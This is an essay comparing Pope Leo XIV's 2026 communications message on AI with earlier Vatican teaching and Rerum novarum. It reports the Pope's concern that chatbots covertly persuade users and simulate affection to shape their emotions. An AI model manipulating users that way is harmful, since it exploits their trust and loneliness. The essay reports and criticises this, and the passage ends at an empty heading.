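# Pope Leo XIV's 2026 communications message and earlier Vatican teaching on AI

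## The 2026 message and the texts that came before it

On 24 January 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message on artificial intelligence for the Catholic Church's sixtieth World Communications Day. Most of its roughly two thousand words are about what chatbots, recommendation algorithms and generated media do to the people who use them. Leo, the first pope from the United States, had been in office for a little over eight months. His predecessor, Francis, had written *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart* for the same occasion exactly two years before Leo's message. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a much longer note comparing artificial intelligence with human intelligence. Judging how far the 2026 message continues that earlier teaching requires comparing the texts' ideas and wording, and considering what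 kind of document the message is.

### World Communications Day

The day goes back to the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. In its decree on the media, *Inter Mirifica* (1963), the council asked every diocese to set aside a day each year to teach Catholics their responsibilities towards the press, film, radio and television. The bishops also wanted people to pray on that day and give money for the Church's media work.

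Dioceses first observed World Communications Day on 7 May 1967. In his message for the day, *Church and Social Communication*, Paul VI (1967) welcomed the new media as part of God's plan and looked forward to worldwide television by satellite. He also warned that modern people were "almost overpowered by a multiplicity of contradictory appeals", and that more powerful media required greater care in their use. He assigned duties to media workers, parents, teachers, young people, public authorities and audiences, and praised any effort to train the critical judgment of readers and viewers. The Vatican's index *Messages World Communications Days* lists a message by Paul VI for every year from 1967 to 1978. John Paul II, Benedict XVI and Francis continued the custom.

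Leo's message has much the same structure as the 1967 text: it welcomes the technology, gives a warning, sets out duties by role, and calls for education. Some of what the 2024 and 2026 messages share may therefore come from this form, which is older than either pope's interest in AI. A shared argument, or a shared reason for a conclusion, is better evidence of a direct link between them than a general resemblance, which proves little.

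On 29 September 2025 the Dicastery for Communication, the Vatican department responsible for media, announced the theme Leo had chosen for the 2026 message. The Vatican's *Press Release of the Dicastery for Communication* (2025) already contained much of the later message in brief, including concerns about monopolized control and about overreliance on AI weakening critical thinking, and a call for schools to teach what the department named Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy. One sentence, on the contribution Catholics should make so that young people learn to think critically and grow in freedom of spirit, appears almost unchanged in the message. Presumably the department helped draft the message, or Leo worked from the department's text. The announcement does not mention chatbots as companions, a subject Leo discussed in two paragraphs of the message in January.

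Leo dated the full text 24 January, the memorial of Saint Francis de Sales, patron saint of journalists, as Pope Francis had done in 2024. The Vatican and most dioceses were to celebrate World Communications Day on 17 May 2026, the Sunday before Pentecost, according to Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026).

Comparing wording is also difficult. The Vatican published the message in ten languages, and its English version differs from the English quoted in that Catholic News Service report. Where the agency has AI as "a dispenser of all information", the Vatican has "a source of all knowledge". The agency's "without authorship, without love" is "without ownership or love" in the Vatican's version. An argument about continuity that depends on a single English noun is therefore weak, and a repeated image or line of reasoning is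 more reliable evidence.

### What Leo wrote

Leo opens with the Greek and Latin words for "person". He writes that the ancient Greeks used *prósōpon*, "face", for the human person because it names what stands before one's gaze, and he connects the Latin word with *per-sonare* and so with the sound of a particular voice. God, he continues, made human beings in his image, called them to life by speaking to them, and became known in the face and voice of Jesus. A human face and voice therefore carry a reflection of God's love, and Leo calls them sacred. For this reason, he takes their simulation seriously. In his account, systems that imitate voices and faces, and with them empathy and friendship, interfere with the supply of information and also intrude on human relationships. He calls the challenge "not technological, but anthropological", meaning that it concerns what a human being is.

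The next part, "Do not renounce your ability to think", starts with social media. Leo argues that algorithms designed to maximize engagement reward quick emotion and penalize the slower effort of understanding. They also sort people into groups that agree and get angry too easily. Trusting AI as an all-knowing friend or an oracle makes this worse. He grants that AI can help with communication tasks, but expects people who habitually avoid the effort of thinking to lose some of their cognitive and emotional skills. In the arts, he warns, generated text, music and video threaten to dismantle much of the creative industry, and the great works of the past become "mere training grounds for machines". The passage ends with the Gospel parable of the talents, in which a servant buries the money his master entrusted to him. Leo compares the servant to people who surrender their imagination to machines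 and so bury the gifts God gave them to grow with.

Leo then discusses simulated relationships, under a heading about being and pretending to be. He writes that bots and "virtual influencers" affect public debate without people knowing what they are dealing with. Chatbots built on large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to generate more) are good at covert persuasion, and they imitate feeling well enough to simulate a relationship. Because they are "excessively 'affectionate'" and always available, they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". Leo thinks this harms society and politics as well as individuals, because people surrounded by systems that reflect their own thoughts lose the chance to meet people who are different from them.

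In the same part, Leo also discusses simulated reality. He says AI models reproduce the prejudices in their data and the worldview of their builders, and can fabricate events, faces and voices. They also present statistical probability as knowledge, when it is at best an approximation of the truth. He thinks the decline of on-the-ground reporting, which is unrelated to AI, also contributes to disinformation, together with the failure to verify sources.

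The last and longest part, "A possible alliance", begins with the power of the handful of companies behind these systems. Leo fears that their control could influence behaviour and even rewrite history, including the Church's. He wants people to guide innovation rather than stop it, and he bases the alliance between people and machines on "responsibility, cooperation and education".

Leo gives responsibility the most space because he goes through it role by role. Those who run platforms should look beyond profit to the common good. Developers should be open about their design principles and moderation systems. Legislators and regulators should protect human dignity, and he thinks suitable rules can keep people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots. Media companies should label AI-generated content clearly and protect the work of journalists. He spends one paragraph on cooperation,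 arguing that no sector can steer AI alone, and three on education. He wants media, information and AI literacy taught at every level of schooling and to older adults and people on the margins, including an understanding of how the AI economy makes money. People should also learn how to protect their image and voice from fraud and deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or pictures of real people.

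### Vatican texts on AI, 2020 to 2026

Leo's message added to a series of statements that had begun six years earlier. The statements differ in kind and authority.

- 28 February 2020: The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned mainly with bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed this voluntary pledge with the academy, which invited other companies, governments and institutions to join.
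- 1 January 2024: Francis gave his message for the Church's World Day of Peace, which popes address to governments as well as believers, to AI. He asked the international community for a binding treaty on its development and use.
- 24 January 2024: In the 2024 message, written for the general public as well as for media professionals, Francis argued that people need a "wisdom of the heart" that they cannot get from machines. He repeated the call for a treaty and put eleven questions about the future of communication.
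- 14 June 2024: Francis spoke on AI to the leaders of the G7 group of large industrial democracies, meeting at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He called for a prohibition on the use of lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that decisions must stay with human beings.
- 28 January 2025: The Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, issued *Antiqua et nova* jointly with the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Francis had approved the note two weeks earlier. The Vatican departments wrote it especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, though they hoped for a wider readership.
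- 10 May 2025: Two days after his election, Leo spoke to the College of Cardinals, the body that had elected him. He explained his choice of name by pointing to Leo XIII, and Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo* (2025) quotes him on AI as a source of "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice and labor".
- 17 June 2025: Leo sent a message to a conference in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance. He quoted Francis's G7 address by name for the point that AI is above all a tool.
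- 10 July 2025: Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, wrote on Leo's behalf to the AI for Good Summit, a United Nations meeting in Geneva. One sentence, on the inability of AI to replicate moral discernment or genuine relationships, closely follows paragraph 32 of *Antiqua et nova*.
- November 2025: Leo wrote to the Builders AI Forum, a gathering in Rome of people who develop AI. He told them that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity.
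- 5 December 2025: Leo received participants in a conference on AI and the care of the environment, and raised the question of how AI could serve the common good instead of concentrating wealth and power.
- 24 January 2026: Leo published the 2026 message, addressed, like Francis's, to "brothers and sisters" in general.
- 25 May 2026: The Vatican published *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo's first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching to the whole Church. He had signed it on 15 May, which the Vatican's bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) identifies as the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on capital and labour.

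Leo himself explicitly connected the last two items. Three days before the encyclical came out, Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”*, repeated his January phrase about an anthropological challenge and hoped that the encyclical would help answer it. The 2026 message's links to earlier texts are harder to establish.

### Who cites whom

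Readers can usually trace the ideas in *Antiqua et nova* to earlier texts. Paragraph 5 presents the document as a response to Francis's call for wisdom of the heart, and paragraph 35 adopts his warning that the word "intelligence" can mislead when applied to machines. The document returns to his 2024 message at the start of its practical half and in its discussion of deepfakes. Paragraphs 114 and 115 quote his definition of wisdom of the heart and his description of what it lets people see. At least six of the numbered notes cite the 2024 message by title and date. Others cite the peace message and the G7 address, and two cite *Rerum novarum*, once on the common good and once on human dignity.

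Length explains some of this. *Antiqua et nova* has 117 paragraphs and covers healthcare, warfare and the environment, subjects that Leo leaves out of a message written for a media day. But short communications messages can cite earlier texts too. Paul VI cited the Council and Pius XII in 1967. In 2024 Francis mentioned his peace message in the first sentence and cited his communications messages of 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2023 in the notes.

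Leo had already named his predecessors in 2025. According to the Vatican newspaper's introduction to his speech of 10 May 2025, printed under the title *Christ our Hope* (2025), he invoked the legacy of both Francis and Leo XIII. A month later he quoted Francis on AI. It would therefore be a mistake to read his silence in January 2026 as a break with Francis.

In the 2026 message, Leo makes almost no reference to earlier Vatican teaching on AI. He does not name Pope Francis or mention *Antiqua et nova*. He compares the digital revolution with the industrial revolution but does not mention Leo XIII, although he chose his papal name largely because of that comparison. The only footnote cites Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop and theologian, on what it means for God to have made human beings in his image. Anyone who claims that the message continues earlier teaching therefore has to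 compare Leo's claims and reasons with those in the older texts.

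## What continuity means in Catholic teaching

The missing citations in the 2026 message settle only whether it has continuity of citation, which means that its author names or quotes an earlier text. Two texts can also have continuity of premises, if their authors start from the same beliefs, for example about what a human being is, and continuity of conclusions, if their authors recommend or condemn the same things. Continuity of method, which is harder to spot, exists when both authors reason from premises to conclusions in the same way, for instance by asking what people need before they judge a device.

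An invented school rule shows that agreeing with a predecessor's conclusion is different from sharing her reasoning. A head teacher writes, "Children learn by talking to one another. Phones stop them talking at lunch, so phones stay in lockers at lunch." Her successor writes, "My predecessor was right to keep phones in lockers at lunch. Thieves took three last term." He cites her and keeps her conclusion, but he replaces her premise about what children need with one about the safety of property. A third head mentions neither of them. He writes that children learn by talking to one another and that pupils new to the language talk through a translation app, so phones are allowed at lunch. He shares the first head's premise and method but reverses her rule.

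Catholic accounts of how teaching develops put more weight on premises than on practical conclusions, which can change with circumstances. They also allow a conclusion to outlast the reasons first given for it. In *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction for theologians, the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith accepted the principle that official teaching "has a validity beyond its argumentation". Someone comparing two documents still needs to record any change in the argument.

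### Four labels for comparing claims

Because a single message can repeat one idea and depart from another, the comparison has to go claim by claim. Four labels cover the possibilities:

- **Repeated:** an earlier Vatican text on AI contains the same claim, with much the same reason behind it. The wording may differ.
- **Sharpened:** an earlier text contains the claim in a more general or more tentative form, and Leo makes it more specific or more forceful, or draws a practical demand from it.
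- **New:** the earlier Vatican texts on AI do not contain the claim.
- **Absent:** an earlier text contains the claim and the 2026 message does not.

None of these labels means "contradicted". A reader still has to check whether a new claim fits the older teaching or clashes with it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* says that only a human being can be a moral agent (paragraph 39) and that AI can only simulate a relationship (paragraph 63). Leo would have broken with that teaching if he had written that a chatbot could be a real friend or that a machine could bear the blame for a decision, but he wrote neither.

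### What each kind of text asks of Catholics

In *Donum veritatis*, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith explained that the response called for by a teaching of the magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops, depends on the kind of teaching and how firmly the Church proposes it. The table adds a likely example of each kind from the texts on AI.

| What the Church is doing | Response it asks for | Likely example |
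|---|---|---|
| Declaring that God has revealed something | The assent of faith | God made human beings in his image |
| Settling definitively a truth closely connected with revelation | Firm acceptance | No claim specific to AI |
| Teaching a doctrine without meaning to settle it definitively | "Religious submission of will and intellect" | The account in *Antiqua et nova* of how human intelligence differs from AI |
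| Judging a question that mixes firm principles with changeable facts or conjecture | Loyal acceptance as the rule, with room for questions | Leo's view that regulation can protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots |

The phrase "religious submission" comes from paragraph 25 of *Lumen gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church. It means an inward acceptance that is more than outward compliance but less than the assent Catholics give to revealed truth. On the mixed questions in the last row, a theologian may question the timing, form or even content of magisterial documents. The Congregation conceded that some documents of this sort "might not be free from all deficiencies", but denied that the magisterium is habitually mistaken in such judgments. It wanted theologians with serious difficulties to take them to Church authorities rather than to the press, and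 it rejected the idea that only infallible teaching is binding.

How Catholics should respond therefore depends on the kind of claim, and a short message can contain several kinds. Leo's statement that God created people in his image calls for the assent of faith, even in a text about media, because its authority comes from scripture. His statement that chatbots are surprisingly good at covert persuasion is an empirical claim that evidence could disprove.

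The type of document matters too. The Congregation told theologians to judge a text's authority by its nature, how insistently the Church repeats the teaching, and how the teaching is expressed. An encyclical ranks highest of the four types that matter here. A doctrinal note comes from a Vatican department, but it shares in the pope's ordinary magisterium (his regular teaching, short of a solemn definition) if he expressly approves it. *Antiqua et nova* has this status because Francis approved it and ordered its publication. It remains the departments' text because he did not use the special form of approval that would have made it his own act.

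A yearly message such as the 2026 one has added weight because the pope is its author, but he writes it for an occasion, and mostly to encourage and warn. Addresses to particular audiences usually carry the least weight, although popes have sometimes used them for important statements.

No simple ranking determines which text to follow when a yearly message and a doctrinal note differ. It depends first on whether they conflict or only emphasize different things. If they conflict on a principle, the note is the better guide, because it was written to explain doctrine and a pope would be unlikely to revise a principle in a passing remark about media. If they conflict on a practical judgment, the later text may reflect new circumstances, and Leo is also free to revise such judgments made by his predecessor's departments.

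Vatican teaching on humanlike AI offers a small example of two texts that differ in tone but agree on the principle. *Antiqua et nova* contains the rule that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person (paragraph 62). Leo XIV grants that the humanlike behaviour of chatbots "can be entertaining" but immediately adds that it is deceptive, especially for the most vulnerable. He is explaining why people enjoy these systems, although the concession might look like a softening of the rule when read alone. He goes on to ask for education that helps people resist treating chatbots as persons.

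### Newman, Benedict XVI and the limits of change

The Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964) states that the pope and bishops do not accept any new public revelation as part of the faith. Yet the Church now teaches about new subjects such as language models. The usual explanation is development of doctrine, the idea that teaching can grow and find new applications without contradicting earlier teaching.

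John Henry Newman, an Anglican priest who became a Catholic in 1845, published the best-known account of development that same year. He wanted to know how to tell the healthy growth of an idea from its corruption. His *Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* gave seven tests, which he renamed "notes" and partly reworded in 1878:

1. Preservation of type: the idea keeps its basic character, as a grown animal is still recognizably the same kind of creature as its young.
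2. Continuity of principles: the rules that guided the earlier teaching still guide the later.
3. Power of assimilation: the idea can absorb material from outside without losing its identity.
4. Logical sequence: the later teaching follows from the earlier, even if nobody worked it out step by step at the time.
5. Anticipation of its future: hints of the later teaching appear early.
6. Conservative action upon its past: the addition protects what came before and does not undo it.
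7. Chronic vigour: the development lasts, whereas corruptions tend to burn out or decay.

Newman was writing about doctrine that developed over centuries, so his last note is of no use for texts written only a year or two apart, and the first is very easy to satisfy. The second, fourth and sixth are more useful. They test whether Leo argues from the same principles as Francis and the two departments, whether his new claims follow from theirs, and whether anything he adds undercuts them. On 1 November 2025, Leo declared Newman a Doctor of the Church, a title for saints whose teaching the Church considers especially valuable.

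Benedict XVI dealt with a more recent and more bitter dispute, over how to interpret the Second Vatican Council. In an address to Vatican officials on 22 December 2005, he described two readings of the Council. One is a reading of "discontinuity and rupture", in which the Council left the old Church behind and began something new. The other is a reading of reform, in which the same Church renews itself. Benedict said that true reform consists of a "combination of continuity and discontinuity at different levels", in which lasting principles continue while decisions about particular historical circumstances can change.

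Benedict's main example was religious freedom. Nineteenth-century popes had condemned the claim that everyone has a right to freedom of worship, but in 1965 the Council affirmed a right to religious freedom. Benedict argued that the earlier popes had been responding to particular forms of liberalism hostile to the Church, so their decisions could change when the situation did. In his view, the Council had recovered a principle that the martyrs of the early Church had died for.

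To a sceptic this looks too convenient. If the Church can condemn a right in one century, affirm it in the next and call the result reform, it could presumably approve any change after the fact by calling whatever it kept a principle and whatever it dropped a passing circumstance. The French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who led the traditionalist opposition to the Council, thought its teaching on religious freedom plainly contradicted earlier teaching. Many liberal Catholics agreed, but welcomed the contradiction.

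The objection has some force, because theologians mostly apply these tests to changes that the Church has already accepted. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith wrote that separating the necessary from the contingent often takes time, and Newman granted that his notes vary in strength. But the tests still exclude some outcomes. A teaching that denied an earlier principle would fail the second note however long it lasted, and appealing to circumstances would not help, because the principle was never a judgment about circumstances. This reply is only convincing if people say which claims are principles before they see the result, which is possible for the teaching on AI. *Antiqua et nova* based human dignity on the image of God and not on what a person can do (paragraph 34), and it presented this as a principle a year before Leo wrote his message. If a later pope tied dignity to ability,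 nobody could plausibly call it a development.

### How Leo describes continuity in the encyclical

Leo gave his own account of continuity four months after the message, in *Magnifica humanitas*. In paragraphs 17, 22 and 27 to 30, he says that social doctrine (the Church's teaching on society, work and the economy) has an unchanging core and also requires renewed listening. This is close to Benedict's distinction between levels.

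Leo also writes that AI challenges social doctrine "from within". This suggests that AI, besides being a new invention to assess, challenges the ideas the Church would use to judge it, such as what work is for or what makes someone a person. The Church could assess an ordinary invention by applying its existing principles unchanged. On this account, Leo expects the Church to understand its own principles better through this challenge, while the core stays fixed.

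The encyclical is good evidence of how Leo understands continuity, but weaker evidence that his January message achieved it, because describing a method later does not show that he followed it earlier. Judging the message's continuity requires comparing its claims with those of earlier Vatican teaching.

### The subjects missing from the 2026 message

Leo leaves out five subjects of *Antiqua et nova*: health care, war, the environment, the survival of humanity and the worship of machines. All five are labelled "absent", but we can't tell from the label whether he disagreed with the earlier teaching, took it for granted or had a different purpose.

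War is the most conspicuous. *Antiqua et nova* argues that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which works against the principle that war must be a last resort in self-defence. It also warns of an arms race and repeats Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. On the environment, it says AI could help to forecast extreme weather and save energy, but warns that the systems use vast amounts of energy and water. It adds that the term "the cloud" helps to hide this by making people forget the machines and cables.

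The departments welcomed AI in health care to help diagnose illness and reach isolated patients. They insisted that humans make the decisions about treatment, and they rejected using AI to ration care mainly by cost or efficiency. They also worried about a "medicine for the rich", in which wealthy people get personalized prevention while others struggle to see a doctor.

*Antiqua et Nova* deals more briefly with existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. It says this risk "demands serious attention", but calls misuse by people with bad intentions the more immediate concern. It discusses worship last, noting that some people turn to AI for meaning that only God can give. It calls substituting a human artefact for God idolatry, and says AI might tempt people more than the idols in the Bible did, because those idols could not speak.

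Leo's silence on war and the environment in his January message was not a change of mind. An omission is evidence of a break only if readers had good reason to expect the subject. If a pope wrote about autonomous weapons and left out the ban on machines choosing to kill, people who supported that ban would worry, but Leo was writing about communication. When the Vatican announced his theme in September 2025, it introduced the subject with algorithms that select people's news and AI that writes whole texts and conversations, which gave readers no reason to expect a discussion of weapons or power stations. Leo had also spoken to a conference on AI and the environment seven weeks before the message, and he returned to both war and the environment in the encyclical.

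A teaching cannot lose standing because one message omits it, but it would gradually lose some if popes stopped repeating it for decades, since insistence is one of the signs of a teaching's weight.

The message's purpose also explains why it does not discuss existential risk, a subject on which the departments had said little that Leo could contradict. He does write that digital technology could radically alter "some of the fundamental pillars of human civilization", but he means damage to human relationships and knowledge, not to the survival of the species. Leo could also have used health care as an example when he wrote about simulated relationships, because the departments feared that machines standing in for doctors and nurses would make sick people lonelier. But a text of two thousand words has to leave out many good examples, and the message already includes the principle behind this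 one.

The message's purpose does less to explain why it omits idolatry. In *Antiqua et nova* the departments had already connected idolatry with companionship. They warned that people who replace relationships with God and others with interactions with technology may end up with "a lifeless image", and referred to two biblical passages about idol worship. Leo XIV comes very close to the same thought when he warns against treating AI as an "oracle" and describes a world of mirrors in which everything is made "in our image and likeness", a phrase God speaks in Genesis. The departments had similarly argued that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity. Leo keeps the religious imagery but never accuses anyone of idolatry. He may have thought the charge too severe for a message that also invites software developers and regulators to cooperate.

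## The name Leo and the comparison with the industrial revolution

The 2026 message also contains little about work. This is more surprising than its omission of war, because Leo XIV had linked AI with labour eight months earlier, when he explained his choice of papal name. The name refers to Leo XIII, whom Catholics remember most for his encyclical on the condition of factory workers.

### What Leo told the cardinals

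*Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (Leo XIV, 2025), the Pope's address of 10 May 2025, is mostly about other subjects. He thanked the cardinals, mourned Francis and asked them to renew their commitment to the path the Church had followed since the Second Vatican Council. He highlighted several points from *Evangelii gaudium*, the 2013 document in which Francis set out his programme, including care for the poor and dialogue with the modern world.

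He explained his name only after this. He said he chose it because he felt called to "continue in this same path", that of the Council and Francis. He had "different reasons", but mainly he chose it because Leo XIII, in *Rerum novarum*, had addressed "the social question" at the time of the "first great industrial revolution". The social question was a nineteenth-century term for the poverty and unrest of the industrial working class. In the next sentence, the only one in which he mentioned AI, Leo XIV said that the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that "pose new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour".

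Leo did not list his other reasons for choosing the name. He joined the new industrial revolution and AI with "and", so he may have been thinking of a wider economic change that includes AI. He described what the Church offers and made no promises about his own priorities.

Many journalists took Leo XIV to be announcing a programme. The headline of Crux's *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence* (2025) leaves out Leo XIII, although the article gives the reasons accurately. Winfield's Associated Press report, *Pope Leo XIV lays out vision for his papacy* (2025), said he had identified AI as "one of the most critical matters facing humanity". In *The digital pontiff*, Heatherington wrote for the Catholic agency OSV News that he had made AI a top issue. A year later, an Associated Press report on the encyclical, PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of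 AI in manifesto* (2026), went further, saying Leo had announced within days of his election that he considered AI "the biggest challenge facing humanity today". In the address, he did not rank AI against any other problem.

The press reading therefore describes the speech poorly, but it was right about what Leo would do later. According to The Pillar's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), commentators expected from that day on that Leo would write about AI in his first major teaching document, and he did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared the encyclical's place in Leo's papacy with that of climate change in Francis's.

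In August 2026, Leo warned that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, 2026). On a flight from Metz to Rome in late September, he told reporters that he could still "sleep at night" but that people should not dismiss warnings about AI (The Dialog, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026). He spoke about AI and jobs in October and November.

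Headlines are weak evidence of a pope's priorities, because reporters who expect him to talk about AI will notice when he does. Two days after the encyclical came out, Leo devoted part of his general audience to the Council's reform of the liturgy, according to a photo caption in the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Shares Vision for Papacy in Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The encyclical is much better evidence, because he had a year to choose its subject and he signed it on the anniversary of *Rerum novarum*. By the end of 2026 AI was plainly one of the main concerns of his pontificate, whether or not he had planned this in May 2025.

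### What Leo XIII taught in *Rerum novarum*

In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII gave several causes for the misery of workers. Governments had abolished the craft guilds in the previous century and put nothing in their place. Lawmakers had set religion aside, lenders charged extortionate interest, and a small number of very rich men controlled hiring and trade. He called the result for the poor a yoke "little better than that of slavery itself".

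In the next twelve paragraphs, Leo XIII rejected the socialist proposal to transfer private property to the community, arguing that workers would be among the first to suffer. He reasoned that a labourer who buys a field with his savings has only changed his wages into another form, so abolishing private ownership would take away his control over what he earned. He added that human beings, unlike animals, can plan for the future and therefore need lasting possessions. He also thought that a man who cultivates land leaves on it "the impress of his personality".

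But he distinguished the right to own wealth from a right to use it as one likes. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, he taught that owners should treat their goods as common to all when others are in need. Once they have provided properly for themselves and their households, they have a duty to give to the poor from what is left. Except in extreme cases, he considered this a duty of charity, which the law does not enforce.

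Leo XIII also rejected the idea that classes are natural enemies. "Capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital," he wrote, and he said both sides had duties. Workers had to do the work they had freely agreed to and avoid violence. Employers had to respect each worker's dignity and could not overwork people or use their poverty to push down their pay. He hoped for harmony between rich and poor but did not expect equality, because he thought unequal fortunes were natural and permanent.

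In his most closely reasoned passage, Leo XIII argued that a wage can be unfair even if the employer and the worker freely agree to it, which many people at the time denied. He wrote that labour is personal, because a worker's strength belongs to him, and if this were all, he could sell it for any price or give it away. But labour is also necessary, because a poor man can stay alive only by working, and he has a duty to stay alive. If he accepts bad terms because he has no better offer, he is a victim of force even though he agreed. Leo XIII concluded that a wage must be enough to support a thrifty worker.

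John A. Ryan, an American priest who wrote about wages, observed in his *Catholic Encyclopedia* article *Rerum Novarum* (1911) that this idea had belonged to traditional teaching for centuries, but that nobody before Leo XIII had stated it with such precision and authority. Under the labels used for the 2026 message, Leo XIII had sharpened an earlier claim.

He looked first to workers' associations to improve conditions. He argued that people have a natural right to form them and that the state may not impose a general ban on them, and he urged Catholics to found their own where the existing ones were hostile to religion. He thought the state had to intervene when nothing else could prevent a harm, but only as far as the harm required, and with special care for the poor. He wanted shorter hours for the heaviest work and wanted employers to keep children out of factories until their bodies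 and minds had developed enough.

### The comparison as an argument

The comparison between the two industrial revolutions is older than Leo XIV's papacy. Francis had told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that a "cognitive industrial revolution" was beginning, according to Brookings' *The unexpected visionary*. Leo XIV repeated the idea and tied it to Leo XIII. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Industrialization raised a social question that existing institutions could not answer.
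2. The Church answered from principles that are true in any age.
3. AI raises a comparable question.
4. The Church should therefore answer it from the same principles.

Leo XIII did not blame machines for the hardships of industrial workers. Thomas Banchoff, a scholar of religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, pointed out in Commonweal magazine in 2025 that Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum novarum* contains no substantive reflection on technology. Banchoff credits Pius XII with being the first pope to relate technology to Church teaching, in his 1953 Christmas address. Leo XIII wrote about guilds, laws, lenders and employers, so his encyclical is most useful for questions about who owns AI and who has to bargain with the owners. It is less useful for questions about how AI affects its users' minds.

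Leo XIII also wrote *Rerum novarum* late. By 1891, British mill owners had been running powered cotton mills for more than a century, and Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had published the *Communist Manifesto* 43 years earlier. This makes it harder to present the encyclical as a model of the Church responding promptly to new things. But the delay let Leo XIII describe hours and wages that everyone could see. *Antiqua et nova* came out a little over two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it partly covered effects that had not yet happened. Early teaching has a better chance of influencing laws and products while people are still designing them, but it is also more likely to be wrong about the facts.

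The objection to step 2 is that Leo XIII was answering socialists as well as employers. He defended private property at length before he listed any of an employer's duties, and a pope without socialist opponents might have written a very different letter. Some of his advice also belongs to its time, such as his view that women were by nature suited to work in the home and his hope that wage-earners would become landowners. Other claims don't depend on the 1890s, such as that human beings must not be used as mere instruments for making money, or that an agreement can be unjust when one side had no choice. The step is sound if it refers to claims like these and not to the whole encyclical. But later readers have to decide which claims last, and critics of the Church's account of development will suspect them of choosing whatever is convenient.

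The strongest statement of the comparison is in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026). He compared himself directly with "the earlier 'Leo'" and described AI as a transformation "of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences".

Studies of employment published in 2026 do not yet show a change on that scale. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in the total number of employees. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving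 youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Leo XIII might have paid more attention to workers' share of national income. The International Business Times (December 2026) reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. If the share for the full year is also below half, it will be the first such year since records began in 1929. AI is only one possible cause, and the figure alone cannot show how much it contributed. On this evidence, AI may be making it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not yet produced anything like the mass poverty that Leo XIII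 described.

Another objection to step 3 is that the harms Leo XIV stresses in his January 2026 message are mostly not economic. He is more worried that people will stop thinking for themselves or grow attached to chatbots. He mentions the industrial revolution only once, to argue that people need digital literacy now as they needed basic literacy then. Anyone who reads the message as a sequel to *Rerum novarum* has to make most of the connection themselves.

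Leo XIII cared about workers' minds and souls. When he listed the workers' interests that the state should protect, he put the soul first, and he complained that excessive labour could "stupefy their minds". But he was writing about employers and employees. A person can close a chatbot much more easily than a parent can give up a wage, so the relationship between a chatbot and its user is less unequal than the one between an employer and a worker.

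Leo XIII's argument about wages may still apply beyond jobs. He held that agreement does not make a bargain fair when one side takes advantage of the other's need, and Leo XIV objects to technology that "exploits our need for relationships". If loneliness can put pressure on people as poverty does, a lonely user's consent does not prove that a company is treating him fairly. Leo XIV does not make this argument in the message, and it is weaker than the original because hunger usually leaves people less choice than loneliness does.

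Leo XIV (2026) himself limits step 4 when he concedes, in paragraph 4 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, that repeating Leo XIII is not enough. He needs to concede this because AI could undermine some of the facts on which Leo XIII relied, as well as raise new cases for the earlier pope's principles.

Leo XIII expected harmony between the classes partly because capital needs labour. Unions depend on this too, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. His case for a just wage also assumes that the poor can live only on what they earn. Yet the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* warns in paragraph 68 that human labour may lose its economic value as AI becomes more powerful. If that happened, a rule about fair pay would protect only people who still had jobs. Everyone else would need either work that society deliberately kept for them or income from another source.

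Leo XIII's principles could support either solution. He taught that everyone has a natural right to obtain what they need to live, which might justify a public income for people whom nobody will hire. He also taught that the poor obtain it through work, which might justify policies to preserve jobs. His encyclical does not settle which is better, because in 1891 he had no reason to imagine owners managing without workers.

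### Work in the Vatican's texts on AI

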